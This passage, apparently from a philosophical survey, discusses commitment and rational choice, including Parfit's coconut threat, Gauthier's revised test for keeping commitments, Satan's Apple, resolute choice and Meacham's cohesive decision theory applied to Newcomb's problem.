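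In Parfit's own example, keeping to the disposition harms the person who has it. Two people live on a desert island and can read each other's dispositions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb in order to enslave the other. The other makes himself into someone who ignores all threats, and can reasonably expect to be left in peace. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If the second man acts on his disposition, both will die.

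At first Gauthier accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational, since the man had good reason to acquire the disposition. He later required that the man *still* have reason to think that acquiring it made his life go better. The coconut threat removes that reason, so the man may hand over the coconut. Parfit responds by supposing that the disposition saved the man's life some time ago. The man is then better off for having acquired it even if it kills him today, so on Gauthier's revised principle he should refuse. Parfit also supposes that a rescue party has just landed, so giving in once more would not even make the man a slave.

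Gauthier could avoid this result by saying that it is rational to act on a disposition only while *having* it is making one's life go better. But that would undermine his defence of keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps someone while she is negotiating an agreement. If she could secretly break the agreement later without endangering any new one, she would do better to lose the disposition just long enough to break her word.

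The table applies each version of the principle to Parfit's cases and to an agent who became disposed to one-box before the forecast.

| Act on the disposition if... | Coconut threat | Coconut threat, disposition once saved his life | Promise one could secretly break | The boxes on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acquiring it seemed beneficial at the time | Refuse and die | Refuse and die | Keep it | Take one |
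| acquiring it still seems to have been beneficial | Hand it over | Refuse and die | Keep it | Take one |
| having it now is beneficial | Hand it over | Hand it over | Break it | Take both |

The principle that saves the man in both versions of the island case also favours two-boxing, because by Monday the disposition to one-box can bring no further benefit.

### Chappell's objection and two replies

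In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Richard Chappell uses Parfit's arguments against a view he finds in both Gauthier and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky holds that a rational person should never envy someone else's mere choices. He imagines a two-boxer, Rachel, who envies a one-boxer, Irene, and claims that Rachel envies only Irene's choice. Chappell answers that Rachel envies Irene's disposition rather than her choice, and wishes she had that disposition so that the predictor would fill the box, but could then surprise the predictor by taking both boxes.

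Chappell also imagines a demon that scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose rational capacities exceed some minimum. People would be better off below the minimum, but that would not make their muddled reasoning any sounder. So a reward for having a disposition cannot by itself make the resulting acts reasonable. Holly Smith makes a similar criticism of Gauthier's inference that if it is rational to become a constrained maximiser, it is rational to cooperate as one.

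One reader of Chappell's essay objected that the demon punishes a way of thinking, whatever it leads people to do. The decision theories that Yudkowsky's circle favours are meant for situations that depend only on what an agent would do, not on why. The objection is fair about the demon, and it distinguishes Newcomb's problem from rewards for being irrational as such. But it doesn't answer the island case, where the bomber responds to what the other man would do if threatened, and refusing the coconut still looks disastrous.

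Another reply is that Rachel's wish makes no sense. If she would take both boxes when the moment came, she was never disposed to take only one, however sincerely she planned to. The predictor rewards a disposition to take one box only if she can't drop it on Monday.

Parfit discusses the corresponding claim about promises, that someone who can suspend her trustworthiness may never have been truly trustworthy. He thinks this doesn't matter, because a person gets into an agreement by *appearing* trustworthy, and someone who sincerely intends to keep her word can appear so and later break it. The same is true of the toxin, since the scholar pays for what she intends at midnight. It is also true to a small extent of a 99% accurate predictor, which leaves the million for one two-boxer in a hundred.

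If the predictor never errs, the reply is correct about who gets what. The predictor rewards only those who will in fact leave the $1,000, so nobody can combine Irene's reward with Rachel's act and end up with $1,001,000. But Rachel can accept this and still give the two-boxer's usual answer, that leaving the $1,000 would not have filled an empty box. It doesn't follow from the predictor's accuracy that Irene has a reason on Monday to leave the $1,000.

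### Gauthier's revision

*Assure and Threaten* is Gauthier's attempt to supply that reason without requiring people to carry out ruinous threats. He begins with a story, adapted from David Hume, about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's a week later. Each would do better if they harvested together. The neighbour will help first if he expects her to help him in return. But she is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once he has helped her, helping him would only leave her worse off. She is a poor liar, and he will believe only a sincere assurance.

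She could give a sincere assurance and later break it, but Gauthier argues that she can't *choose* both together, because someone who plans to break an assurance isn't sincere in giving it. Giving the assurance and honouring it is the best course of action she can choose as a whole. If she always picks the act with the best results from then on, she will have to harvest alone. Gauthier therefore judges a way of deliberating by its entire effect on the agent's life, including the opportunities it opens up.

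But some assurances aren't worth honouring. Suppose someone promises to meet a friend come what may, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview. If the friend would suffer only a minor inconvenience, Gauthier thinks it rational to break the promise. But if a buyer offers $100 for an object that is worth that much to her, and later realises that the seller would have accepted $50, Gauthier thinks she should still pay the $100, even though a lower offer would have been better for her. He treats the cases differently because the first person would have been better off making no promise, whereas the buyer would have done no better by making no offer.

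This leads him to a test for someone who has made a commitment and must now decide whether to keep it:

1. She considers the best act that is compatible with the commitment, and estimates how well her life will go if she does it.
2. She estimates how well her life would have gone if she had never made a commitment of this kind.
3. If the first estimate is at least as high as the second, she keeps the commitment. If it is lower, she does whatever is now best for her, as though she had never committed herself.

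The second estimate is only a benchmark. It describes what would have happened if the past had been different, so it may not correspond to anything she can still do.

The test supports assurances but not failed threats. In Gauthier's example of a threat, two farms share a lane. The owners have always maintained it together, but the one further from the road now proposes to stop, reasoning that his neighbour needs her stretch and will maintain it anyway. She threatens to let it decay if he stops, but he still does. The table compares her position with the harvest and the toxin.

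| Commitment that has fallen due | If she had never made it | If she keeps it | If she drops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance of help, after the neighbour has helped her | She harvests alone (her worst outcome) | She receives help and returns it (second best) | She receives help for nothing (best) |
| Threat to let the lane decay, after the neighbour has stopped helping | She maintains it alone (second best) | Nobody maintains it (worst) | She maintains it alone (second best) |
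| Intention to drink the toxin, after the million has arrived | No money and no illness | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | $1,000,000 |

Keeping the assurance leaves her better off than if she had never given it, whereas carrying out the threat leaves her worse off than if she had never made it. This difference extends beyond these examples, because an assurance has usually already brought the benefit she wanted by the time she has to keep it, while she has to carry out a threat only when it has failed to bring one. Gauthier concludes that she can't sincerely make such a threat, since she knows that carrying it out would be irrational.

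He also concludes that it is rational to drink the toxin. To those who find this mad, he points out that they would probably agree to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to release the toxin into their mouths at eight, if that was the only way to convince the scholar. Deciding to drink, he argues, achieves the same thing without the miserable night. But this argument shows only the value of being committed, which nobody disputes. The person on the couch has bound herself, so her case doesn't show what someone who still has a choice should do.

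### What the revised test leaves out

Gauthier's test judges a commitment by how it has turned out, which causes a problem when the outcome is uncertain. In his example, harvesting without help is worth 5 to a farmer. If her neighbour helps and she helps in return, she has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting nothing. Exchanging help has an expected value of 6.4, so she should want to assure him that she will return his help. But if she turns out to be unlucky, the test releases her from that commitment, and the neighbour can work this out. He would get 10 if she returned his help, 0 if she didn't, and 9 if he never helped her. An 80% chance of 10 is worth only 8 to him, so he doesn't help, and she gets 5.

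Gauthier's solution is to let people commit themselves to general policies. A firm might have a policy of retaliating whenever competitors cut their prices. Retaliating may lose money in a particular case, but the firm can still be better off than it would have been without the policy. Such a policy can make it rational to carry out some failed threats, but not what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, where carrying out even one would lose more than the policy had ever gained or could be expected to gain.

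Even this may not resolve the coconut case. If the man's policy of ignoring threats once saved his life, applying the test to the policy still seems to imply that he should refuse. Gauthier does allow people to reconsider when their circumstances differ greatly from what they expected, and the rescue party's arrival might count as such a change. But a man who had foreseen both a lapse and a rescue when he adopted the policy could not reconsider on these grounds.

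### The test applied to the boxes

Suppose that on Thursday the agent sincerely decides to take one box, and that the predictor is 99% accurate about people who have made such decisions. On Monday, keeping to the plan has an expected value of $990,000. If she had never made it, she would have been an ordinary two-boxer, with an expected value of $11,000. The plan passes the test, so she should leave the $1,000. The test compares keeping the plan with never having made it, so the extra $1,000 she could expect by abandoning it now doesn't affect the result. The hitchhiker's promise to pay also passes, since without it he would still be in the desert.

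When both boxes are transparent, her choice depends on what she sees. If the million is there, keeping to the plan gives her far more than she could have expected without it, so she leaves the $1,000. If the large box is empty, her plan has failed, much like a threat that didn't deter. Taking only the empty box would give her nothing, which is less than she could have expected without the plan, so she takes the $1,000.

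This flexibility loses her no money if the predictor considers only what she would do on seeing a full box. But suppose it fills the box only for people who would leave the $1,000 even on seeing the box empty. Such a person could expect $990,000 in advance. An agent who accepts Gauthier's test can expect only $11,000, because she knows she would take the $1,000 on seeing the empty box and so can't sincerely plan to leave it. If she expected to meet many such predictors, a general policy of leaving the $1,000 might solve the problem, because the occasional loss of $1,000 would be small compared with the millions gained from the policy.

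The more serious limitation concerns the usual version of the problem, in which the agent first hears of the boxes on Monday and has made no commitment that taking both would violate. Gauthier holds that in such cases she should choose whichever act will make her life go best from then on. Since he judges acts by their expected consequences, this means taking both boxes. On Fisher's theory, even this agent should take only one.

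### Causing an act and justifying it

Both sides accept that an agent can have good reason to make herself later take one box, drink the toxin or return her neighbour's help. Parfit even allows that these acts "should" be performed, in the sense that it should be true that she will perform them. But he denies that this makes the acts rational. He thinks the reason to acquire the disposition explains why she later acts on it, but doesn't count in favour of the act.

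Gauthier holds that when an intention has effects of its own, a person's reasons for acting can come from her reasons for forming the intention. He admits that the opposing view is formally consistent, but objects that it requires a rational person who wants the scholar's million to outwit her own rationality. That seems a strange requirement when an alternative theory is available.

How strong this complaint is depends partly on whether people can intend to do what they believe will be irrational. Gauthier and Kavka both think that a rational person can't form such an intention just by deciding to. If they are right, someone who believes on Thursday that two-boxing will be rational on Monday can't resolve to one-box, and her belief may cost her a million dollars. Parfit replies that there are other ways to acquire a disposition, such as drugs or hypnosis, though these have drawbacks. He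 also argues that even if it would pay her to believe that one-boxing is rational, this wouldn't make the belief true. Gauthier grants that if a demon rewarded false beliefs about rationality, it would be rational to hold them, but they would still be false.

Gauthier's own theory is also partly open to this complaint. A sincere apocalyptic threat might save someone from disaster, but a person who accepts his theory can't make one. Gauthier acknowledges this, and concludes that no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them will seem best from every point in time. He therefore can't reject a theory just because its followers sometimes miss out on a benefit that other people could get. He has to argue that his theory gives a better account of which benefits an agent must forgo, and that the million an agent got because of her plan on Thursday gives her a reason to leave the $1,000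 on Monday. Parfit and Lewis would ask what leaving it will achieve, and Gauthier agrees that by then it will achieve nothing.

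## What do binding and resolve achieve for someone who can use them?

An agent who hears of the boxes on Thursday, before the predictor studies her, might bind herself in either of the senses Meacham distinguishes. She might have extra options, like the lawyer's order, or extra willpower that ensures she always carries out her plans.

Meacham defines the extra options using a decision tree, a diagram that branches wherever the agent has a choice. He adds one "binding act" to each branching point for every comprehensive strategy, which is a function that assigns an available act to each decision problem she might face. Each binding act takes her straight to the outcome she would have reached by following its strategy. He also allows partial binding acts, which fix some later choices and leave the rest open.

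Someone who follows CDT or EDT can do better with extra options but, according to Meacham, not with extra willpower. If her plan agrees with what her theory will recommend when the time comes, she would have carried it out anyway. If it disagrees, she can't carry it out and still follow that theory. For example, someone who simply resolves to leave the $1,000, and does leave it, is no longer choosing by CDT on Monday.

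### Satan's Apple

Binding can be valuable even when nobody is predicting anything. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that she has answered every offer within a finite time. She is expelled from the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces, but faces no penalty if she takes only finitely many.

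In Meacham's numerical version, the first piece is half the apple and is worth 1/2 to Eve, the next is a quarter and is worth 1/4, and so on. Expulsion is worth -10 to her. She is sure that her answer to one offer neither influences her other answers nor gives evidence about them.

She gains 1/2 by taking the first piece, whatever she does with the others. If she takes only finitely many others, one more won't get her expelled. If she takes infinitely many others, she will be expelled whether or not she takes this one. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she takes them all. The pieces together are worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and expulsion brings her total to −9. If she had refused every piece, she would have had 0.

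Foreseeing all of this before the first offer makes no difference to Eve, because the first piece is worth having even if she knows she will take all the others. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, a later discussion of the case, finds a close analogy with intransitive preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. It also argues that although the preferences of agents like Eve have no obvious defect, these agents are open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the trader worse off.

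An ordinary plan doesn't help her either. Suppose she decides to take the first million pieces and then stop. When Satan offers the next piece, she is free to change her mind, and that piece is also worth a little to her. To make the result easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom cares only about her and decides whether to accept one piece. An adviser who can't influence the others does best for Eve by accepting his piece. Their combined choices get her expelled, though none of them has made a mistake.

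Suppose Eve can bind herself at the start. If she binds herself to take only the first ten pieces, she gets about 0.999 and stays in the Garden. One more piece would always be slightly better, so no finite number is best, and Arntzenius and colleagues can advise her only to pick a large one. But any finite number keeps her in the Garden, and both CDT and EDT permit her to bind herself to one.

The binding has to be extremely secure. Suppose that after she commits to stopping, she still has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece. Because infinitely many pieces remain, she will take infinitely many of them with probability 1. In Newcomb's problem, the binding can be much less secure. An agent whose commitment occasionally fails can still expect to find the million, as long as the predictor still usually forecasts one-boxing.

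An intention alone can be enough when the agent loses nothing by carrying it out. Arntzenius and colleagues describe Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a large prize if he says "1" on infinitely many of them. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time. They think that if he can form an intention at the start to keep saying "1", and this would make him more likely to do so, he is irrational not to form it. Fred never has a reason to abandon his intention, whereas Eve has one every time Satan offers her another piece, as does the agent who can see $1,000 in the transparent box.

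### Is it a fair excuse that the agent couldn't bind herself?

Arntzenius and colleagues defend causal decision theory despite what happens to Eve. In their view, certain situations punish rational people "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". Meacham turns this into a general claim, which he calls the Binding Principle: if a theory has a counterintuitive result that arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory. (He sets aside contrived theories whose advice explicitly depends on whether the agent can bind herself.)

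The principle would excuse EDT as well as CDT. Meacham shows this with a case of Frank Arntzenius's in which the Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. Before each game the agent must bet on one of the teams:

| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

A bet on the Yankees has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and a bet on the Red Sox has an expected value of −$0.70. But just before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it.

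Suppose she follows EDT. If she hears that she will win, she bets on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays $2 and a winning bet on the Yankees pays $1. If she hears that she will lose, she also bets on the Red Sox, because she would then lose $1 instead of $2. She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time, and over ten games she can expect to win once and lose nine times, which leaves her $7 down. In Meacham's account, a follower of CDT ignores the predictor because its predictions have no causal effect on the game. She bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to finish $7 up.

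The causal agent's $7, and therefore the $14 gap between the theories, depends on her staying unsure which bet she will place until she places it. If she thinks she is equally likely to place either bet, the predictor's announcement leaves her 90% confident that the Yankees will win. But if she is already more than about 82% sure that she will bet on the Yankees, and then hears that she will lose, a Red Sox win becomes probable enough for CDT to favour switching to the Red Sox.

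Even so, the case shows that EDT's followers can need to bind themselves. Before the series begins, EDT assigns always betting on the Yankees an expected value $14 higher than always betting on the Red Sox. An agent who knows how she will respond to the predictor should be willing to pay up to $14 to commit to betting on the Yankees throughout.

Under the Binding Principle, an EDT follower's losses at baseball wouldn't count against EDT, and neither would its followers' poor results when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. But CDT's poor results would still count against it if the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born. She can't bind herself in time to influence the forecast, so if she follows CDT she will take both boxes even if every binding act is available to her. Meacham therefore concludes that the principle, which Arntzenius and colleagues use to defend CDT, would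 strengthen the "why ain'cha rich?" argument against CDT.

Meacham argues that "why ain'cha rich?" has force only when a theory's followers can foresee that they would do better by choosing differently. On this view, the objection fails in a matching case against EDT, where an agent has known from the start what both boxes contain. EDT would never recommend that she bind herself to one-box, and she would usually end up poor, but she always expects one-boxing to cost her $1,000.

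### Binding and tossing a coin

Meacham himself rejects the Binding Principle because it resembles a defence of CDT that he finds unconvincing. The defence concerns a man who must spend tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death will be waiting in one of the two cities, chosen on the basis of a highly reliable prediction of where the man will go, and he will die if he goes to that city. The more confident he becomes that he will go to one city, the better the other looks by the standard of CDT, so whichever he settles on, the other then seems preferable.

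Some defenders of CDT respond that the instability disappears if the man can choose at random. If he tosses a fair coin whose result Death can't predict, he has a 50% chance of surviving. Meacham answers that this is a different decision problem. The original man had two options and almost no hope of surviving, whereas this one also has a coin whose result even a superb predictor can't foresee. Such a coin would be useful, but so would omniscience, and nobody thinks we should ignore a theory's bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

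The same objection applies to binding. Eve would be all right if she could bind herself, but that is a different situation from the one she is in. Meacham accepts a weaker excuse, that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. That doesn't help here, because some theories allow an unbound Eve to stop. One is his own cohesive decision theory, on which she should do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do.

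Schwarz is more sympathetic to the idea that an ideally rational agent could bind herself, and he has argued elsewhere that she could also randomise. He attributes the view about binding to Arntzenius and colleagues, but they explicitly deny that lacking the ability is a defect of rationality. On Schwarz's view, Eve's expulsion shows how someone falls short of the ideal, so it needn't count against a theory of ideal choice. But Meacham's complaint about randomising still seems to apply. People want to know how to choose with the abilities they have, and a theory that covers only agents with perfect coins or unbreakable commitments leaves out most of what made it interesting.

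A defender of CDT may not need an excuse for Eve's disaster. Greene agrees with Meacham that blaming her inability to bind herself is no defence, but points out that each act leading to the disaster was the most effective one available. Someone who thinks that rationality concerns only the effects of acts should accept that rational agents sometimes end up badly off in this way. This is the two-boxer's reply applied to a case without a predictor, and it will satisfy much the same people.

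### Three ways of dealing with one's later choices

McClennen disagreed. He described his project as "a brief for rationality as a positive capacity, not a liability". On his view, Eve needs no binding act, because adopting a plan to stop can be enough to make stopping rational.

A story in Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, gives a small decision tree on which to compare this with the alternatives. Ulysses is leaving the office and wants to go home to his wife Penelope, dinner and a good night's sleep. The way home passes a bar called the Sirens. He knows that once his friends call out to him he will prefer to join them, not because he will have lost his reason but because his preferences will have changed. He could avoid the bar by taking another route. With invented numbers for how good each outcome seems to him at the office, his choices are:

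- Take the longer route home (8).
- Take the usual route, and on reaching the bar either
  - walk on home (10), or
  - go in (3).

A myopic chooser picks whichever plan looks best now without asking whether he will carry it out. He takes the usual route, intending to walk past the bar, but when he gets there he chooses again and goes in. The outcome is worth 3 by the standards he had at the office.

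A sophisticated chooser first predicts what he will do at the bar. Since he expects to go in, he treats walking past as unavailable. That leaves the longer route, worth 8, and an evening of drinking, worth 3, so he takes the longer route. The social theorist Jon Elster recommends precautions like this, which remove an option a person expects to misuse.

A resolute chooser plans to take the usual route and walk past the bar. When he reaches it, he walks on because that was his plan. He gets 10 and loses nothing to a detour.

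At the bar, the myopic and sophisticated choosers both decide as though the tree began there. Both rely on an assumption McClennen calls separability, which is that the rational choice at any point depends only on what can still happen from that point on, so an earlier plan makes no difference in itself. Resolute choice gives up this assumption.

Arntzenius and colleagues rely on something very like it when they refuse to call Eve's *series* of choices irrational. They argue that people face individual decisions at particular times, so a standard that applied only to whole series could not motivate anyone. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, defends a similar position on the grounds that an agent controls only her present choice. If two people in a prisoner's dilemma both refuse to cooperate, each would have preferred mutual cooperation, but neither could have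 brought it about alone. He thinks it is likewise irrelevant to what I should do now what would happen if I chose differently at other times.

McClennen's side can reply that the analogy with two people begs the question. A person makes a plan for Monday to settle what she will do, not merely to forecast what somebody else will do, and separability rules out in advance that the plan could succeed by giving her a reason. This reply shows that the causal theorist has assumed the plan gives her no reason, but it doesn't show that the assumption is false.

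In Ulysses's case one might also ask why his preferences at the office should count for more than his preferences at the bar. That question doesn't arise with the boxes, because the agent wants money on both Thursday and Monday. Suppose the lawyer charges $5,000 and the predictor is 99% accurate whether or not the agent has bound herself. A myopic agent plans on Thursday to take one box, takes both on Monday, and can expect $11,000. A sophisticated agent hires the lawyer and can expect $985,000. A resolute agent can expect $990,000 without a lawyer. If there is no lawyer to hire, the sophisticated agent's expectation falls to $11,000, while the resolute agent's stays the same.

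Resolve also saves Eve, who has no other way out. Meacham notes that once she has planned to stop after a certain number of pieces, McClennen's theory requires her to stop there. Cohesive decision theory only permits her to.

Greene compares McClennen's resolution to an anchor. The agent drops it when she sees which plan is best, and later does whatever was best from that point. This fixes the time of evaluation, which Gauthier's original rule left open. The anchor has to stay where it is. If she were free to form a new resolution whenever a better plan appeared, she would form one on Sunday, after the forecast, and be no more resolute than anyone else.

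### Can a decision give someone a reason?

Some writers doubt that resolute choice is even possible. According to Verbeek, Elster defines preferring one thing to another as choosing it when offered both. On that definition, Ulysses can't walk past a bar he would prefer to enter. Verbeek rejects the definition, as the economist Amartya Sen did before him. He treats preferences as comparative judgements of value, which a person can fail to act on.

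The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro argues that a genuine decision removes the other options, so once Ulysses has really decided to go home, he can't go into the bar. This would turn every sincere resolution into a binding act and erase the difference between Meacham's two notions. But Verbeek objects that Shapiro's view would also make a genuine decision a perfect cure for weakness of will. If Ulysses ended up in the bar after all, we could say only that he had never really decided to go home. We couldn't criticise him for failing to do what he had decided, even though that seems to be what went wrong.

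Verbeek prefers the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of plans, on which breaking a plan is possible but usually irrational. Bratman points out that people have limited time, information and powers of reasoning, so they settle some questions early and leave the details for later. Someone who plans to attend a conference doesn't yet decide what to have for breakfast there, but she stops considering attending a faculty meeting on the same day. Plans help only if people don't keep reopening them, so Bratman thinks people should stick to their plans unless they learn something new.

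This reason for keeping to a plan differs from McClennen's. As Verbeek develops the account, Ulysses should decide at the office because he has grounds to distrust the judgement he will make outside the bar, with his friends shouting and no time to think. Verbeek contrasts him with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls revolting and has noticed that slightly older boys do not. Mark expects his preferences to change, but he has no reason to think his later judgement will be worse, so he shouldn't resolve now to avoid girls for life. McClennen's resolute chooser doesn't have to distrust herself, because she keeps to her plan on the grounds that it was the best one and she adopted it.

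In Newcomb's problem, distrusting her own judgment gives the agent little reason to keep her plan. On Monday she only has to work out that two boxes contain $1,000 more than one, and she is unlikely to get this wrong. Bratman's point about not reopening plans gives her somewhat more reason. She learns nothing on Monday that she didn't expect on Thursday, so a person with good planning habits might take the one box without thinking about it again. But the habit is valuable because reconsidering takes time and effort and people make mistakes, and here reconsidering takes only a moment and earns her $1,000.

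There is also a worry that Ulysses would be creating a reason out of nothing. If the reasons at the bar favour going in, how could the mere fact that he decided otherwise tip the balance? Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Verbeek considers two attempts to avoid it:

- John Broome argues that a decision creates no reason, but that a person who has made one is required either to carry it out or to reconsider it. Ulysses would be inconsistent if he entered the bar while still having decided to go home.
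- Govert den Hartogh compares an earlier decision to a doctor's orders. It is rational to follow them because the doctor is in a better position to judge, and likewise Ulysses at the office is in a better position than Ulysses at the bar.

Neither would give the agent much reason to leave the $1,000 behind. She can satisfy Broome's requirement by openly changing her mind on Monday. And she was in no better position on Thursday to judge what would be best for her on Monday.

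Verbeek himself accepts that decisions sometimes create reasons. In his example, a mother has one treat and two equally deserving children, Peter and Jane. She decides to give it to Peter if a coin lands heads and to Jane if it lands tails. When it lands tails, fairness requires her to give the treat to Jane, but if she had assigned the sides the other way round, it would have required her to give it to Peter. This is a convincing case of a decision changing what someone ought to do, but it works because the decision gives Jane a fair claim against her mother. Nobody has a claim against an agent who takes a second box. The case therefore refutes the general objection to bootstrapping, but it doesn't show that a private resolution about money can create a reason.

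### An agent who had no warning

Even if resolutions give people reasons, they do so only for someone who has made one. In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has had no warning and has resolved nothing. Greene points out that McClennen's theory then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. Resolving on the spot wouldn't change this, because by then the best available plan is to take both.

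The table gives the expected payoff of each kind of agent when the predictor is 99% accurate and the lawyer charges $5,000.

| | Warned on Thursday, lawyer available | Warned on Thursday, no lawyer | Not warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated follower of CDT | $985,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Resolute chooser | $990,000 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

She might have resolved years ago to take one box from any predictor she met. But she could have done this only if she had thought of such predictors, and the resolution would have come too late if this predictor had made its forecast before she was born.

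That is awkward for anyone who adopted resolute choice on the grounds that rational people should not do predictably badly. In *The Newxin puzzle*, Andreou (2008) uses a constructed choice situation to examine what follows from revising our picture of practical rationality to fit practical success more closely. She argues that this approach leads to a more radical revision than the debate had suggested. Greene credits her with the general point, about theories like McClennen's, that a rule requiring an actual commitment will sometimes bring less success than one requiring only a hypothetical commitment. So any reason the unwarned agent has to leave the $1,000 behind must come from a resolution she would or should have made but did not.

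## Can an agent act on a commitment it never made?

An agent who first hears of the boxes on Monday has made no commitment, but she can still work out which one she would have wanted to make. Under the cohesive decision theory that Meacham formulates, she should act on that commitment. Greene distinguishes theories of this kind, which rely on a hypothetical commitment, from theories like McClennen's, which rely on an actual one. McClennen did allow, in a footnote that Greene quotes, that what an agent would have resolved to do, had she considered the matter, might bear on what she should do now, but he didn't develop the idea.

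Fisher's theory is hypothetical in the same way, but he judges dispositions from the critical point, whereas Meacham judges strategies by the agent's initial beliefs. Meacham offers his theory mainly to show that a rule can keep unbound agents out of disasters like Eve's, and he doesn't claim it is correct.

### The formula

Meacham defines a decision problem as three things taken together: the agent's current degrees of belief, her current utilities and the acts available to her. Since a comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every such problem, it is a plan for a whole life, however that life turns out. Its cohesive expected utility is

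CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w)

CS is the proposition that the agent will follow a particular comprehensive strategy. The sum runs over every possibility w, and iu(w) is the value she initially placed on w. The term ic(w : CS) is her initial degree of belief in w, supposing she follows the strategy. As in ordinary expected utility, the colon stands for conditional probability in the evidential version of the theory and for imaging in the causal version. The agent finds the strategy with the highest total and performs the act it assigns to the problem she now faces.

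A lot depends on what "initial" means. Meacham considers the first beliefs the agent ever had, but finds this choice arbitrary, since one could equally well use her last ones. He prefers ur-priors, the degrees of belief she ought to have if she had no evidence. Objective Bayesians think everyone ought to have the same ur-priors, while subjective Bayesians let them differ. A third option, which he credits to Dennis Whitcomb, is to use the initial beliefs of an ideal subject in her situation.

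The formula has an awkward consequence for people whose values change. Suppose someone initially cared only about the happiness of sentient beings and now cares only about money. Her initial utilities still rank the strategies, so she should go on promoting happiness. She may also have no idea what her initial beliefs were. Meacham's second formula deals with both difficulties:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) · Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) · u(wⱼ)

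Here u stands for her present utilities, so the person who now cares about money should pursue money. Each icᵢ is one hypothesis about what her initial beliefs were, and cr(icᵢ) is her present confidence in it. The inner sum gives the strategy's value according to one hypothesis, and the outer sum averages these values, weighted by her confidence in each hypothesis. If she is 70% confident in a hypothesis on which a strategy is worth 10, and 30% confident in one on which it is worth 20, the strategy scores 13. This version needs only her current beliefs and utilities and her available acts, as CDT and EDT do.

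### No resolve required

Cohesive decision theory, unlike resolute choice, doesn't require an agent to have thought of the problem in advance, made a plan and kept to it. As Meacham points out, the theory is a rule that prescribes acts to agents in decision problems, and it requires no more foresight or willpower than CDT does. An agent who accepts it judges on Monday that leaving the $1,000 behind is the rational act, so she isn't acting against her own judgment when she leaves it.

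An agent who ranks strategies by her initial beliefs can still act on what she has learned since, because her current beliefs are part of the decision problem. A strategy can therefore prescribe different acts for different states of information. For example, a sensible strategy prescribes taking an umbrella in problems where she believes it will rain and leaving it at home in problems where she believes it won't.

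In everyday cases this leads to the same choices as the standard theories. A strategy's value is a sum with one part for each thing she might learn. If what she would do after seeing clouds has no bearing on what happens when the sky is clear, or on how likely clouds are, she can maximise each part separately. Following the best strategy then means maximising expected utility given whatever she has learned. The choices can differ when the parts interact, as they do if a predictor decides what she will see by working out how she would respond to it.

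### Verdicts on the boxes

Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate, and consider two strategies that differ only in what an agent does when she meets such a predictor. In the evidential version, she evaluates each strategy by supposing that she follows it. If the meeting takes place, the one-boxing strategy is worth $990,000 and the two-boxing strategy is worth $11,000. Even if her initial beliefs make the meeting extremely unlikely, this shrinks the difference between the strategies without changing which is better, so she should take one box.

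This assumes that nothing else she might meet treats one-boxers and two-boxers differently. Schwarz imagines a demon who puts the million in a box only for people who would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's original problem. If she initially thought this demon was as likely and as accurate as the ordinary predictor, the one-boxing strategy would lose its advantage.

When both boxes are transparent, the evidential version disagrees with EDT, because it ranks strategies by beliefs that don't include what the agent has seen. With contrary agents excluded from the game, three strategies remain:

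- Take one box whatever she sees. This is worth $990,000.
- Take both boxes whatever she sees. This is worth $11,000.
- Take one box if she sees the million, and both if she doesn't. Either forecast would then come true, and Meacham supposes that a stingy predictor leaves the box empty. This is worth about $1,000.

So she should take one box whatever she sees. Usually she will see the million and leave a visible $1,000 beside it, which Meacham counts among the theory's counterintuitive results. In one game out of a hundred the predictor makes a mistake and she sees an empty box, and then she should take the empty box and go home with nothing. Unlike Gauthier's revised test, cohesive decision theory makes no exception for plans that have turned out badly. (If the predictor considers only what she would do on seeing the million, the best strategy does let her take the $1,000 beside an empty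 box.)

In the causal version, the answer depends on whether the strategy could influence the forecast. If the predictor has not yet made the forecast when she evaluates the strategies, following the one-boxing strategy makes the predictor likely to fill the box, just as signing the lawyer's order on Thursday does. If the predictor has already made the forecast, no strategy can affect the contents, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more.

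| | Opaque box | Both boxes transparent |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Take both | Take both |
| EDT | Take one | Take both |
| Cohesive, evidential | Take one | Take one |
| Cohesive, causal, forecast still to come | Take one | Take one |
| Cohesive, causal, forecast already past | Take both | Take both |

The evidential version looks like the safer way to secure one-boxing, but, like any theory that ranks dispositions by what they are evidence of, it seems to imply that Susan should not smoke, whereas the causal version implies that she should. Greene concludes that cohesive decision theory needs the causal reading to get this case right, unless some form of the tickle defence succeeds.

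### Advice to someone who expects to drink

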